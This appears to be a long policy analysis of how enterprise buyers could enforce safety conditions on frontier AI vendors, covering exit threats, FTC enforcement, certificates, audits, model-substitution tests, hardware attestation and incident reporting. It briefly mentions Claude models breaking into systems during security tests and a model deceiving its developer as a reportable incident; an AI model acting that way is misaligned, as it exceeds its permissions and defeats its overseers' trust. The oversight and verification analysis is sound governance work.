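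Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition. It argued that if one company paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A coalition that imposes the same condition on every vendor would weaken this argument.

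It might even trigger one of the remaining commitments. Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' precautions, and to delay development if necessary, once it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Reports from a coalition's evaluators could supply part of that evidence.

### Whether buyers would leave

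Lost business is probably the largest penalty a coalition can impose, because the cap on damages doesn't limit it. Under Anthropic's standard terms, a customer can leave without proving anything. Under OpenAI's, a customer that has committed to a minimum spend owes the unpaid balance at once if the agreement ends, unless the customer ended it for cause. Some customers commit for several years. The software company ServiceNow signed a three-year deal with OpenAI in January 2026 that reportedly includes a revenue commitment, according to SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026).

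A customer that is free to leave may still prefer to stay. Suppose a coalition member spends $2 million a year with a vendor, and switching would cost $1.5 million in rewritten software, new tests and staff training. A rival sells an equally good model at the same price. The vendor has skipped some safety tests, but the member has lost nothing as a result so far. Leaving would cost the member $1.5 million, and most of the benefit would go to other people, so it would prefer that the other members leave instead.

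The vendor can work this out too. If 200 such members provide $400 million of revenue a year, half of it profit, the size of the penalty depends on how many the vendor expects to go:

| Who leaves | Profit lost | Gap needed to deter a $50 million breach |
|---|---|---|
| Every member, for two years | $400 million | 0.125 |
| A quarter of the members, for one year | $50 million | 1 |

A gap of 1 means that the coalition penalises every breach and never punishes a compliant vendor by mistake, which no audit can achieve.

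The small number of frontier vendors also makes enforcement harder. If all of them fail the same condition, members have to drop the condition or do without frontier models. A vendor can also end its contract with a demanding customer, which Anthropic's terms allow on 30 days' notice.

Members can still make their threat to leave a vendor more believable. A company has less to lose by leaving if it runs its routine work on a cheaper model and keeps a second vendor's model connected and tested. Lauren Kornutick, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, advises companies to require independent assessments when they buy AI and to ask whether they need frontier models for everything (TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026)).

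Members could also agree on a smaller step that they would actually take, such as giving the vendor no new projects for six months. This is easy because new projects have no existing software to rewrite. They would need legal advice first, since American antitrust law can treat a joint refusal to buy as an illegal boycott.

### False claims and the FTC

Public authorities can act on safety claims even when no customer has a contract worth enforcing. On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, sent Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency wants records of security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Its staff could then compare what the companies told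 the public with what they did.

An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and said they concerned potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The investigation had become public two weeks earlier, one day after technology leaders signed the White House accord (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026).

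On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC is seeking evidence and may never bring a case. But a group of state attorneys general has sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

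Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive, but it does need a claim that could be false. "We take safety seriously" is close to ordinary sales talk, and almost any company could produce evidence for it. But if a vendor writes "our bioweapon filters cover every use of our models", a single log of unfiltered chats is enough to disprove it.

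The FTC also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. This could matter a great deal for alignment, because neither the buyer nor the vendor can observe it. A vendor that advertised "our model is aligned" might be in trouble even if nobody could show that the model was misaligned. The FTC could ask what evidence the vendor had when it made the claim, which is much easier to settle than whether the model is aligned.

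In most cases the FTC can't fine a company for its first deceptive claim. Instead it obtains an order, typically for 20 years, that forbids similar claims. A company that breaks the order can then be fined over $50,000 per violation.

Enforcement against false claims also gives vendors a reason to claim less. A company that calls its goals "not hard commitments" gives a regulator little to disprove. Regulators generally can't make a vendor issue a specific claim, but a customer can refuse to buy without one. If the coalition also requires the vendor to publish the claim, the FTC and the state attorneys general can act if it is false, even if the members decide that leaving the vendor would cost them too much.

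## When certificates and questionnaires become paperwork

Many buyers ask a vendor only for documents it already has, such as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an accountant's SOC 2 report and a completed security questionnaire. They never ask for a specific safety claim. A condition that requires only these documents can easily become a paperwork condition, which a vendor meets with documents that would look the same whether or not its practice is safe.

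A buyer may learn very little from certificates and questionnaires, even accurate ones. Suppose 95 per cent of safe vendors and 90 per cent of dangerous ones can obtain a certificate. A buyer who thinks a vendor is equally likely to be safe or dangerous should lower the probability of danger only from 50 to 49 per cent after seeing the certificate. A missing certificate would matter more, raising the probability to 67 per cent.

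### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) is a management-system standard, so auditors judge an organisation's procedures for handling AI rather than the AI itself. The standard leaves the most important decisions to the organisation.

The company first decides which of its activities the system covers. It sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, then assesses how likely each risk is and how it could affect the company, individuals and society. It chooses controls, which are measures to reduce the risks, and compares them with a reference list. It can leave out any control on the list if it records a justification. Finally, managers it has designated accept whatever risk remains.

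Private certification bodies do the audits. ISO/IEC (2025), a companion standard for those bodies, covers follow-up audits and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates, so a company has to keep its system running after it passes to stay certified.

A dangerous vendor could still pass. The standard sets no maximum level of risk, so a vendor could decide that a 1-in-100 yearly chance of catastrophe is acceptable and have a manager sign off on it. It could also leave its most capable research models out of scope. Even a vendor with sensible risk criteria might choose controls that fail, and ISO/IEC acknowledges that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

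Anthropic has held a certificate since January 2025. It introduced its main bioweapon filters that May, so the eleven months in which its contractor chats ran without them almost certainly came after certification. This doesn't show that the certificate was wrong, since the standard requires companies to correct lapses when they occur, and the contractors' work may have been out of scope. But a buyer who relied on the certificate would have had no reason to suspect the gap.

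The think tank CEPA calls the certificate "AI's first global trust mark" and lists Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among its holders. CEPA also notes that the certificate doesn't guarantee, for example, that nobody can misuse Claude.

Vendors describe the certificate in different ways. Anthropic (2025) said it underscored the company's "commitment to AI safety", and listed testing "to verify systems behave as intended" among the elements of its framework. The certifier, Schellman, audited the management system, but a hurried reader could conclude that it had found that Claude behaves as intended. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* states more plainly that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes the company's system as covering its consumer and business products and models, a description that doesn't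 mention models still in development.

### SOC 2 reports

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on a company's controls over its computer systems. According to the Journal of Accountancy, it contains the company's description of its system, a statement by its managers that the description is fair and the controls are suitable, and the accountant's opinion on both. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

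Even when the accountant gives a clean opinion, the controls are judged against the company's own promises. In the sample opinion in Keiter's *What you need to know about the auditor opinion in SOC 2*, the accountant finds that the controls were suitably designed to give reasonable assurance about the company's "service commitments and system requirements". The company also writes the description that lists its controls. An accountant who finds that some of them don't exist may ask managers to delete them from the description, according to a passage of the profession's guide that Unified Compliance reproduces. Customers then read an accurate description, but may never learn that the company had claimed controls it didn't have.

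The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. None covers harm a model might do to people outside the contract. A vendor with good password controls and backups could therefore receive a clean audit opinion and still sell a model that helps an attacker design a pathogen. OpenAI states that its report for the first half of 2025 covered every category except processing integrity, which concerns whether a system's processing is complete and accurate.

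On narrower matters, the report is better evidence than a certificate. A Type 2 report lists the accountant's tests and their results, so a member can see, for example, whether employees kept their accounts after leaving. The accountant can give a clean opinion even when some tests failed, so members should read the results too.

Buyers should also check which products the audit report covers. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight business products and three audit programmes (SOC 2 and two ISO standards for security and privacy). In July, six of the products were in scope for all three programmes, and the other two products were each in scope for only two.

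### Questionnaires

A vendor questionnaire records the vendor's own answers, and usually nobody checks them. Some large buyers write their own questionnaires, while others use a standard one. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes one for cloud services, and the 2021 version had 261 questions. A company that completes it can join the first level of STAR, the Alliance's public registry.

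OpenAI's security page shows how a self-assessment can look like an outside check. The page says that the registry has "evaluated" OpenAI's services, but the badge below that text reads "Self-Assessment".

A dangerous vendor may not need to lie on a safety questionnaire. It can truthfully answer yes to "Do you test your models for dangerous capabilities before release?" if one employee ran one test for an afternoon and managers ignored the result. A buyer with 300 suppliers will probably note the answer and move on to the next question.

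### When effort follows the measure

Asking for documents could even make a vendor less safe. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied workers with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A strong reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may spend less time encouraging their curiosity.

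Suppose a vendor has 100 safety specialists and can't quickly hire more. It assigns *x* of them to write documents and the rest to look for dangerous flaws in its models. The output of each group grows with the square root of its size, so four times as many people produce twice as much. In millions of dollars, the vendor gains √*x* from the documents and twice the square root of the other group's size from the search. It therefore maximises

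√*x* + 2√(100 − *x*),

which gives *x* = 20. A coalition then offers business worth a further 3√*x* for better documents, because it can see them but can't see the search. The vendor now maximises

4√*x* + 2√(100 − *x*),

which gives *x* = 80.

| | Before the offer | After the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff writing documents | 20 | 80 |
| Staff looking for flaws | 80 | 20 |
| Output of documents | 4.5 | 8.9 |
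| Output of the search for flaws | 8.9 | 4.5 |

The number of documents has doubled and the search finds half as much, although nobody has lied. A buyer who saw only the documents would think the vendor had improved.

The loss in safety depends on the number of specialists being fixed. If the vendor could hire as many as it wanted at about $112,000 each, it would keep all 80 on the search and hire 300 more people to write documents. The coalition's demand would then waste money without reducing safety. Real vendors are probably somewhere in between, because they can easily hire people to fill in questionnaires but not people who can find dangerous flaws in a frontier model.

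Holmström and Milgrom's analysis suggests two remedies. An employer can weaken the reward for the measured task, or give the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. A vendor with a separate compliance department has divided the tasks this way, which protects the specialists' time. But the people who write the documents may know little about the specialists' work.

### Policies that don't affect the work

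The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan had described this separation earlier, in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many formal rules because outsiders expect them, not because the rules help with the work. When a rule gets in the way, the organisation keeps it on paper and lets staff carry on as before. It also tends to avoid close inspection and choose goals it can easily show it has met. Hospitals, for instance, count the patients they treat rather than those they cure. Meyer and Rowan did not think this required bad faith, since people inside and outside the organisation often trust that everyone is doing their job.

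In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell added a distinction between policy–practice decoupling, where an organisation has a rule but doesn't follow it, and means–ends decoupling, where it follows the rule but the rule does little for its stated purpose. They argued that closer monitoring makes means–ends decoupling more common, because organisations under scrutiny carry out their policies whether or not the policies work.

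An auditor with access to records and staff has a fair chance of catching policy–practice decoupling, for example when a vendor skips its release checklist. Stricter audits don't help with means–ends decoupling, for example when a vendor runs every test on the checklist but the tests can't reveal whether the model is aligned. The audit would confirm only that the vendor had run the tests.

### What certified factories did

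Researchers have tested whether management-system standards change anything, mostly by studying older standards for the environment (ISO 14001) and quality (ISO 9001), and have found some evidence that they do.

Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared more than 3,000 American industrial plants in *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005). After adjusting for earlier emissions and past compliance with the law, they found that plants certified under ISO 14001 reduced their emissions more than other plants did. Certification is voluntary, so plants already planning to pollute less may be more likely to seek it. Potoski and Prakash corrected for this statistically, but the correction depends on how accurately their model explains why plants join.

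The outside audit may be part of the reason. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) studied Responsible Care, a pledge by American chemical companies that didn't require outside certification at the time. Its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than companies that had not joined.

An average can also hide large differences among certified plants. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann surveyed certified American plants about how thoroughly they had implemented ISO 14001, and compared the answers with environmental data (*Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, 2011). After certification, plants that implemented the standard poorly had worse environmental performance than those that implemented it well, though both held the same certificate. Managers described their own plants, so the survey may well understate the number of poor implementers. The finding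 is compatible with Potoski and Prakash's, because the plants that implemented the standard well could account for most of the average gain.

In an earlier study, published in 2006, Christmann and Glen Taylor found that how thoroughly certified companies in China followed their quality standard depended partly on whether customers monitored them and might punish them for falling short. This is encouraging for a buyer coalition, provided it checks how the vendor uses the system and doesn't just collect the certificate.

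A certificate may also improve something other than what the buyer cares about. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that didn't. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales, employment and wages grew faster. Some of the extra sales may have come from customers who required the certificate. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. A buyer who treated the certificate as evidence of safe workplaces would have been mostly wrong, though this isn't a failure of ISO 9001, which isn't a safety standard.

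A company can also meet a standard in its factories while its products cause harm. Volkswagen's factories had ISO 14001 certificates while the company was selling diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and fully applied the pollution controls only during those tests.

Potoski and Prakash could do their study because American plants have to report their emissions. Nobody can yet repeat it for ISO/IEC 42001 and alignment, because there is no agreed measure of alignment for comparing certified and uncertified vendors. Researchers could study narrower outcomes, such as how quickly vendors fix security flaws, but the evidence from factories justifies only modest optimism about those.

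### Scoring pledges

Outsiders have tried to make voluntary pledges more useful by scoring how well companies keep them. Sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and awarded a point only if the company had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13.

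These scores measure disclosure, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of the 11 may have had good security and chosen not to disclose it, which can be sensible. A company could also earn the point by publishing a policy that its staff ignored.

Several other points were easy to get. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound, but many of them made no models that produce either. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did something that undermined those steps.

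The wording of the commitments caused much of the difficulty. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and initially disagreed on about a quarter of them. A coalition that copied a promise to "empower" safety teams into its contracts would have the same disagreements with its vendors, with money at stake. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company had met them.

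Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) goes further. The institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, gave seven experts evidence on nine companies, collected up to 3 June from public material and a survey of the companies. The experts graded each company in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. The best grades in each area, from the summary that Future of Life Institute published, differ widely:

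| Area | Indicators | Best grade |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ |
| Current harms | 9 | B- |
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ |

The index scores both disclosure and safety. The information sharing area measures disclosure, while the evidence on current harms includes models' benchmark results. In the other areas, experts judge whether a company's plans and tests are adequate. This is closer to what a buyer wants to know, but the experts depend heavily on what the company published or wrote in the survey. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

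The institute's advice on how companies could raise their grades also mixes publishing documents with changing how a company operates. DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai could each start by publishing a full safety framework, which they might do without changing how they train or test their models. The institute's first recommendation to OpenAI is to stop its leaders from overriding its Safety Advisory Group, which would change who makes decisions.

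A company can also weaken a pledge after someone has scored it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the findings suggest that the voluntary system began eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The index at least recorded the retreat and recommended that Anthropic reverse it.

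A coalition could use the index to decide which vendors to question first. Requiring "at least a C" in a contract would be risky because the experts choose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential. A vendor that dropped to a C- couldn't find out exactly why, and an arbitrator couldn't check the grade.

### What a paper trail is good for

People who defend these documents can argue that they make a vendor record its decisions and make somebody answer for them, even if they don't prove the vendor is safe. Under ISO/IEC 42001, for example, a company must document how it assessed its risks, assign responsibility for the system, and have designated managers accept the remaining risk. After an accident, investigators could ask who accepted that risk and what that person knew.

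A coalition can use some of these records before anything goes wrong. It could ask for the vendor's criteria for acceptable risk and the document in which the vendor lists its controls and justifies the ones it left out. A vendor that had written "1 in 100" in those criteria would then have to defend the number to its customers. The standard lets the company decide how much of this to share, so the coalition would have to require disclosure as part of the condition.

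False paperwork can also be grounds for a fraud claim. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne agreed to pay $9 million, without admitting liability, to settle allegations that it had misled the US government about how well it met the cybersecurity requirements in its contracts. A former employee who had worked on the company's cybersecurity brought the case. Unless an insider, an audit or a leak exposes it, a false answer can go undetected for years.

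Private buyers have a harder time, because they can't use the law that protects the government from false claims. They normally have to show that the vendor knew a statement of fact was false, that the buyer relied on it and that the buyer lost something as a result. A vendor's standard terms may also exclude anything said outside the contract. California law generally doesn't let a company contract out of liability for its own fraud, but attaching the vendor's answers to the contract as warranties is simpler, because the buyer then doesn't have to prove what the vendor knew.

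A questionnaire needs to ask for specific claims that could be shown to be false. A coalition could ask which version of a model the vendor tested, with which tests, on what dates, and which manager approved the release after seeing the results, rather than whether the vendor tests its models. An evaluator with access to the vendor's records could check the answers in an afternoon.

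## Ten conditions a buyer coalition could set, tested one by one

The table tests ten possible conditions against the four requirements. "Enforceable now" means members could detect a breach from public documents, an evaluator's published statement or tests of the service they buy. "Enforceable with an audit" means someone first needs access to the vendor's records. "Paperwork" means no check available today would distinguish a vendor that meets the condition from one that doesn't.

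| Condition | Defined? | Measurable? | Can an outsider check it? | Possible consequence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The vendor serves the model that the evaluator tested, and gives notice of changes | Yes, by version and settings | Yes, statistically | Large changes, through ordinary purchases | Service credit, then exit | Enforceable now, except for small or partial changes |
| 2. The vendor meets a security standard | Yes, if the contract names a level | Partly | With access to systems and staff | Repair deadline, then exit | Enforceable with an audit |
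| 3. The vendor reports serious incidents to customers within a fixed time | Yes, with a list of events | Yes, in days | With access to logs | Fixed sum per day late | Enforceable with an audit |
| 4. The vendor publishes a risk report before release | Yes | Yes, by date | Yes | No payment for the new model | Enforceable now |
| 5. A named outside evaluator has stated access and may publish | Yes, with a list of what it may see | Yes, item by item | Yes, from the evaluator's own statement | No new projects, then exit | Enforceable now |
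| 6. The vendor followed its own release procedure | As precisely as the vendor wrote it | Yes, step by step | With access to records | Service credit, then exit | Enforceable with an audit |
| 7. The vendor pauses training or stays under a compute limit | A limit, yes; a pause, with difficulty | Yes, in chip-hours | Not if the vendor hides a run | Exit, after the run | Paperwork for now |
| 8. The vendor monitors internal use of unreleased models | Yes, as a share of use | Yes | With access to logs | Repair deadline, then exit | Enforceable with an audit |
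| 9. The model is aligned | No | No | No | None with a reliable trigger | Paperwork |
| 10. Catastrophic risk is below a stated number | Yes | No | No | Exit, probably too late | Paperwork |

### Condition 1: serving the model that the evaluator tested

An evaluator's report is of little use to a member if the vendor serves a different model from the one evaluated. Vendors can cut costs by quantizing a model, which means storing its weights less precisely, or by sending some requests to a smaller model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) acknowledges that users can't currently check which model answered them, and that judging by the answers alone is unreliable.

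*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample problem in statistics. An auditor sends the same prompts to a reference copy of the model and to the commercial service. Models choose their words partly at random, so two answers from the same model usually differ, and a single mismatch doesn't show that the service is running a different model. The auditor therefore collects several answers to each prompt from both sources and compares the two sets.

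The test lines up two answers to the same prompt and finds the share of positions where they have the same character. Let *s*_RR be the average share for two reference answers, *s*_SS for two answers from the service, and *s*_RS for one of each. The distance between the two sources is

*D* = *s*_RR + *s*_SS − 2*s*_RS.

If both run the same model, the three averages are equal apart from chance, and *D* is close to zero. If reference answers agree with each other at 24 per cent of positions, the service's answers at 28 per cent, and mixed pairs at 20 per cent, then *D* = 0.24 + 0.28 − 0.40 = 0.12. To see whether chance could explain this, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers into two random groups and recalculates *D*. If fewer than 1 shuffle in 100 gives a distance that large, the auditor concludes that the models differ, at the 1 per cent significance level.

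Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt from each source, it had a median power of 77 per cent, so it would catch a typical alteration about three times in four. It always detected a swap between unrelated models, and caught swaps between close relatives in the Llama family about three-quarters of the time. It often detected a short round of extra training on 1,000 examples, but was much less likely to detect a slight reduction in numerical precision.

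In the summer of 2024, they then tested 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses to which customers send requests. Nine companies ran them, serving four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published. Some of the eleven differed more than an entirely different model would have. The most expensive audit cost 93 cents.

Quantization, a hidden watermark or a wrongly set parameter could each explain a difference, so the result doesn't show that anyone cheated. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes of this kind, though. Distance was only moderately correlated with differences in accuracy on programming tasks, so a large distance didn't always mean worse answers. Liang had co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and its endpoints all passed. The paper discloses the connection, and the code is public,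 so anyone can rerun the test.

Frontier vendors usually keep their weights secret, which creates a difficulty for a coalition that this audit didn't face. The evaluator would have to collect reference answers while testing the model before release, and keep the prompts confidential. It could later send the same prompts from ordinary customer accounts, which the vendor couldn't easily recognise. Weekly tests of five vendors at the 1 per cent significance level would produce two or three false alarms a year, so a single alarm should lead to a second test before any penalty.

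Partial substitution is much harder to catch. If a vendor sends a fraction *f* of requests to another model, the expected distance falls to *f*² times its value under full substitution, so replacing one answer in ten cuts it to a hundredth. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) looks instead for individual answers that would be very unusual for the advertised model. Partial substitution adds a few of these, whereas an honest change of settings tends to shift all the answers somewhat. In the paper's experiments, the method detected low rates of substitution with few queries.

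Other researchers have tried to make checks cheaper or more exact. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) investigates whether one-token answers to trivial prompts can identify a model, since auditing many endpoints continuously has to cost cents. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that draws one answer from the service and about 100 from a local copy of the model, then checks whether the service's words are as probable as they should be. If the model's weights are secret, only an evaluator with access to them could use this method. The paper's own approach uses a shared random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices, so that an evaluator can rerun a request and expect almost the same words.

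A vendor trying to avoid detection can probably still defeat the cheaper tests. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), Cai and colleagues tried output-based tests in adversarial scenarios and concluded that software alone was unreliable against subtle substitutions. Resellers are another risk, so members should buy directly or make the reseller accept the same condition. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) studies deceptive claims by unofficial services that resell access to models.

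#### Cryptographic proofs

With a cryptographic proof, the vendor commits to a set of weights and later proves that those weights produced a given answer, without revealing them. The customer doesn't have to infer the model from its answers. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. Anthropic has now built and open-sourced FlashProve, a prototype for language models. Using it costs 70 to 95 times as much as running the model normally, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

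That is too much computing for every answer but may be practical for spot checks. If a vendor had replaced 1 per cent of its answers, 300 random challenges would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one replaced answer. If each proof takes 95 times the computing of an ordinary answer, 300 proofs would use as much as 28,500 ordinary answers, which is little for a coalition that sends millions of requests. The vendor must not know in advance which answers members will challenge. The evaluator also has to record the commitment when it tests the model, because otherwise the proofs show only that the vendor used the same model throughout.

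#### Hardware attestation and its limits

Hardware attestation is cheaper to run. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into a chip. When a server starts, it computes a hash of the software it loads. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes, and it can cover the model weights too. The chip signs the hash together with a random number the customer has just sent, so the vendor can't reuse an old reply. The customer verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with the one the evaluator recorded.

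Apple runs part of its AI service in a similar way. An iPhone will send a request only to servers whose software appears in a public log. Recent processors from Intel and AMD, and Nvidia's AI chips since the H100, also support attestation.

The main weakness for a coalition is that the party under inspection controls the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing under $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and extracted signing keys from current Intel and AMD systems. Someone with such a key can forge an attestation. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside what the technology is meant to prevent. That may be reasonable for a customer who fears hackers and trusts the data centre, but a coalition wants protection from the operator.

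A vendor could also attest one server and send the requests to another. Customers can prevent this by encrypting each request so that only the attested server can read it. Frequent software updates are a practical problem, because even a harmless update changes the hash, and someone then has to approve the new version. Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. A server can also run the right weights while a filter elsewhere in the service is switched off.

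#### A strong clause

A coalition could already use a clause like this one:

> (a) The Vendor shall serve Members only model versions whose hashes appear in a report signed by the Evaluator.
>
> (b) The Vendor shall give Members 14 days' notice before it moves them to another such version or changes the system prompt, safety filters or routing. It may make an urgent change to the filters at once if it notifies Members within 24 hours.
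>
> (c) The Evaluator may test the service through accounts that it does not disclose to the Vendor. If the Evaluator finds a difference from the reference answers at the 1 per cent level in each of two tests, run on different days with different prompts, the Vendor shall within five business days give the Evaluator records that explain the difference.
>
> (d) If the records show a change without notice, or the Vendor does not provide them, each Member shall receive a credit of 10 per cent of that month's fees and may end its contract without charge within 90 days.

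An unchanged service would fail both tests only about once in 10,000 pairs. After two failures, the vendor has to explain the difference, so members don't need to prove what caused it. The evaluator would have to collect new reference answers after each announced change, because a new system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions to the model) also alters the answers.

### Condition 2: a security standard

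A coalition can easily check whether a vendor holds a security certificate, but this condition covers too little because the certified controls may leave out the storage of model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, offers a better starting point with five security levels, defined by the attackers each should stop, from amateurs to the most capable states. A coalition could require one of these levels and specify which systems must meet it.

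Auditors can then inspect access records and hire testers to try to steal a dummy file from where the vendor keeps its weights. The vendor fails if the testers succeed. If they don't, better-funded attackers may still be able to, so the result supports a claim about the lower levels much more strongly than one about the highest. Sharing the details with members would help attackers, so members would have to settle for the auditor's finding, a deadline for repairs, and confirmation that the vendor met it.

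### Condition 3: reporting serious incidents

Vendors already have duties to report some incidents to public authorities. The main ones differ in their deadlines and legal force:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | State Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
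| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the vendor determines that an incident occurred | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act |

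None of them requires the vendor to tell its customers, so a contract that did would add something even where the law applies. The definitions also leave gaps. California's covers a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer that materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-ins by Claude models during security tests probably fall outside it because nobody was hurt, though they might count as serious cybersecurity breaches under the EU code. A coalition should therefore write its own list of reportable incidents, which could include any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems, any theft of weights, and any safety filter that was off for more than a day.

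A buyer would struggle to detect an incident that a vendor failed to report. If the incident harmed someone outside the vendor, the victim may make it public, but an incident that stays inside the vendor has no outside witness. From 2027, California will publish a yearly summary of the incidents reported to it. The summary won't name vendors, but if it lists more incidents than the coalition was notified of, the coalition could ask each of its vendors to explain the difference.

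The coalition could also require a monthly statement that the vendor searched its logs and found either nothing or the incidents listed. A vendor that left out an incident it knew about would have made a false statement, which is easier to act on than silence. An evaluator could check the search by staging incidents without telling the staff who look for them. If those staff miss one incident in five, there is an 89 per cent chance that they will miss at least one of ten staged incidents. This exercise tests whether the vendor finds incidents, but managers could still hide a real one after staff had found it.

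### Condition 4: a risk report before release

Anyone can compare the date of a report with the date of a release. California requires large vendors to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model. A coalition could ask for the full report two weeks before release, so members have time to read it and decide whether to switch. The clause should define release as the first use by anyone outside the vendor, because otherwise a preview for selected customers can run for months before the report is due.

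The condition is enforceable, but the vendor still controls the report's contents. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei, the company's chief executive, as writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A list of questions that the report must answer would help. For example, it could require the results of every named test, including those from earlier versions of the model. Members would still need an evaluator to check whether the answers were complete.

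### Condition 5: a named evaluator with stated access

This condition is unusually easy to enforce because the evaluator can say whether the vendor met it. The contract lists what the evaluator may see, and the evaluator publishes a report marking each item as received, refused or redacted. Members don't need to understand the evidence to see that the vendor refused access to, for example, its training logs.

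Buyers do need to trust the evaluator's interpretation of the evidence. METR acknowledged in November that much of the redacted evidence on AI speeding up Anthropic's research had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with the same access might reach a different conclusion, and a coalition could pay for one where the stakes are high. Anthropic accepts that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, and a contract could require this of both evaluators. Governments could also set this condition when they buy AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audits of frontier AI in their procurement rules, with especially strong requirements for health and defence.

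### Condition 6: following the release procedure

An auditor can compare a written procedure with dated records of who ran which test and who approved the release. The coalition should attach the procedure to the contract so that the vendor can't remedy a breach by rewriting the procedure. The condition is worthless if the procedure is vague, since almost any meeting would satisfy a requirement that "senior staff will consider the results".

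Sampling is the other weak point. In the earlier example, a vendor skipped its procedure in five of 200 release decisions. An auditor would have to examine 90 of the 200 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. A vendor makes far fewer major releases, perhaps a dozen a year, so the auditor can examine all of those and sample the minor ones.

### Condition 7: pausing training or limiting compute

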